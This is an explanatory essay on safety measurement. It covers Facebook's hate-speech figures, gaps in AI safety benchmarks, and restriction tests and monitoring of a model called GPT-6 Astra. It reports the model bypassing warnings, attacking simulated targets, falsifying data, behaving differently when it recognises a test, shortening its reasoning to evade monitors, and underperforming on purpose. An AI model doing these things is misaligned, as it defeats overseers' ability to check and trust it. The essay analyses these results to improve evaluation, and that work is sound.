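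Journalists sometimes changed the denominator without saying so. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. He was probably citing the proactive rate, which is the share of removed posts that Facebook found. If so, the Inquirer reversed the fraction by reporting it as the share of found posts that Facebook removed.

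The internal estimates were all far below 97%, but they didn't all count the same thing either. Gizmodo quotes one document that put the share of hate speech Facebook acted on at about 2%, and another that said it deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted. Geek News Central's *Facebook Still Has A Problem With Hate Speech* (2021) relays the Wall Street Journal's version, in which AI systems removed posts responsible for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Removing one post that a million people would have seen raises the share of views removed far more than the share of posts removed.

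Rosen accepted that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that a better measure is prevalence, the share of content views that are of hate speech. Prevalence was about 0.05%, or five views in 10,000, and had fallen by almost half over the previous three quarters. He also objected to judging Facebook by removals alone. When its systems flag a post as possible hate speech, but without enough certainty to delete it, Facebook can show the post to fewer people, which reduces prevalence without adding to removals.

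Prevalence counts the hate speech that Facebook failed to remove, and the company can't improve the figure by ignoring user reports. To estimate it, someone has to judge a sample of everything people see, including posts that no system or user has flagged.

But prevalence measures what users experience, not how well Facebook enforces its rules. A site that deleted nothing would also report 0.05% if hate speech made up that share of views. The figure would halve if people viewed twice as much content overall but saw as much hate speech as before. Prevalence is also an average, so at that rate someone who views 200 posts a day would see a hateful one about every ten days, but members of a group that attracts a lot of abuse might see far more.

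Outsiders also had to trust Facebook's count. Media Matters, a US media watchdog, objected that nobody could independently verify the 0.05%. Rosen said outside experts had broadly approved of the company's methods and that Facebook had committed to an audit by the accounting firm EY.

### Risks that nobody has listed

AI developers can't sample failures that they haven't thought to look for. When Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, they also sorted them by how well people knew and understood the risk being tested:

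| Type of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Bias, or a fixed list of jailbreaks | 170 |
| Expected but not yet well understood | New jailbreaks found by automated search | 33 |
| Documented elsewhere but rarely tested as a safety risk | Worse performance on unfamiliar data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | Herd behaviour among several AI agents | 2 |

The imbalance arises partly because a tester has to know roughly what to look for before writing a prompt and a scoring rule, and an unforeseen risk becomes a known one as soon as somebody finds it. Much of the work on unforeseen risks is exploratory and never becomes a benchmark, so the two benchmarks in the last row don't mean that researchers spend only 1% of their effort on those risks. The third row is harder to excuse, since researchers had already documented those problems.

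A developer that ran all 210 benchmarks could truthfully claim to have covered every risk on its list. Readers would often struggle to tell what the list left out, because only 72 of the benchmarks (34%) specify the risks they cover. Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark also state which risks it excludes. The documentation for a jailbreak benchmark, for example, could include a warning that it doesn't test manipulation over several messages. That wouldn't reveal unforeseen risks, but it would stop readers from mistaking a gap in the test for evidence of safety.

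### Tests in which GPT-6 Astra never failed

The GPT-6 Astra system card includes several tests of whether the model respects restrictions. In some of them, OpenAI recorded no failures at all:

| What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying or bypassing a command that a safety reviewer had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Attacking a planted service that was off limits | 55.4% | 0% |
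| Following improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Working around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |

The second test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges in which a model has to capture a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI put a second flag in a nearby service that was easier to attack but outside the task. Astra solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time, so it had a reason to take the shortcut in nearly every run, and it never tried to. These runs weren't padding, and the improvement over Sol is very large.

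OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in the real world, because the test involved only two planted services and one unusual kind of task. If 3,000 such runs had produced no attack, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1%, but only for runs of that kind. The last row of the table shows how much the kind of restriction matters. Astra never tried to get around the safety reviewer, but in nearly one run in five it tried to get around a warning from the software it was using.

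A small change to a test can also turn a rate of zero into a nonzero one. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra caused no service disruptions when it worked without a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. With the policy, which should have made it more careful, the rate was 0.3%. The difference could easily be chance, but it shows that the zero in the first test didn't mean Astra would never cause a disruption.

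The UK's AI Security Institute found a more serious failure by building a different test. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked simulated internet targets, behaviour much like what OpenAI's planted service was meant to detect. The institute also reports that Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after only automated replies. OpenAI had designed its test after a security incident in which difficult ExploitGym problems were central. Such a test is useful, but it covers a failure that the developer already knows about.

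### When the model recognises the test

A test result predicts ordinary behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, as a driver slows down near a speed camera. In that case, even a large number of test runs is a poor sample of the model's ordinary behaviour.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra for three days before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41.1% of runs across Apollo's tests at one reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

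Suppose a tester runs 300 tests without a failure, but the model recognises half of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. The recognised tests are padding, because they couldn't have produced a failure. Only the other 150 count as evidence, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 2%. That correction would be modest if the model recognised tests at random, but it may be most likely to recognise the ones with the most obvious temptations. The remaining 150 would then include few real opportunities to misbehave.

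Even this correction cannot be precise, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. The bias can also exaggerate the danger. The AI Security Institute points out that Astra might have attacked the internet targets only because it correctly concluded that they were simulated. When a model reasons about whether it is being tested, OpenAI suggests treating the results much like those from tests the model saw during training.

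### What a monitor reads and what it catches

Tests can miss a lot, so developers also monitor their models in use. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's internal activity that involves tools, including training and testing, and that it has extended similar monitoring to outside customers. METR's October 2026 review found that some of OpenAI's internal activity had previously been outside the monitored total.

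Complete monitoring doesn't mean that the monitor catches everything. If misbehaviour is spread evenly over a model's activity:

share of misbehaviour caught = share of activity monitored × share of monitored misbehaviour recognised

A monitor that reads 90% of activity and recognises 60% of the misbehaviour in it would catch 54% of all misbehaviour. Extending it to all activity would raise this only to 60%. The extra coverage matters more if a model can distinguish monitored from unmonitored activity, because it could then misbehave only where the monitor would catch none of it.

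The second factor may be getting worse. In OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning could make it write much less of it, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. Astra could also underperform on purpose without being noticed when OpenAI asked it to. These were artificial tests in which OpenAI was trying to make the model evade its monitors, so they don't show how often Astra does this unprompted.

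The company that runs a model usually also decides what to log and what counts as an incident. Lin and colleagues note that this doesn't make its figures invalid, since often nobody else has the data, but outsiders need to know how the company made those choices.

An auditor could check the first factor with a list that the monitoring team didn't compile, such as hardware records of every job that ran on the company's computers. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of those jobs at random and finds 285 in the monitor's logs. Coverage is then about 95%, with a margin of error of two or three percentage points. If the auditor had instead picked 300 jobs from the logs, the result would have been 100% no matter how many jobs the monitor had missed.

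To check the second factor, a tester can plant cases of misbehaviour, just as Inozemtseva and Holmes used planted changes to test software. OpenAI already uses synthetic cases to check its monitor. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 planted cases and has also caught 40 real ones, a reasonable estimate is that there were 50 real cases and it missed ten. This works only if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as the real ones, because obvious fakes would make the monitor look better than it is.

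### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Chen and colleagues call the number of unfound faults in a program unknowable. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can still give a rough estimate. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then catches a second batch and counts the marked ones. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch probably included about half of the fish in the lake.

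Two teams searching separately for flaws in an AI system can do the same. Suppose team A finds 60 flaws and team B finds 40, of which 24 are also on A's list. A found 24 of B's 40, or 60%. If A was just as likely to find any other flaw, its 60 flaws are about 60% of the total, so there are about 100:

estimated total = (A's flaws × B's flaws) / flaws that both found = (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

Together the teams found 76 different flaws, which leaves about 24 that neither found. The estimated total is sensitive to how many flaws both teams found. It would be 133 with 18 shared flaws, and 80 with 30.

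The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find, but real flaws vary a great deal. Suppose there are 50 easy flaws that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones that each team has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 50 flaws and they share 41, so the formula gives a total of 61. The teams would have found 59 between them and would conclude that about two were left, when there were 41. Teams that use the same tools or read the same papers make the underestimate worse, because they tend to find the same flaws.

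A company can reduce this error by combining searches that work in different ways, such as automated attacks, human testers and user reports. It also has to record every search that found each flaw. Facebook's proactive rate is based only on who found each post first, so it leaves out the overlap required for the formula.

Capture-recapture also can't count flaws that neither team has any chance of finding. If the system had another 100 flaws of a kind that neither team knew how to look for, the teams would still find 60 and 40 with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 100.
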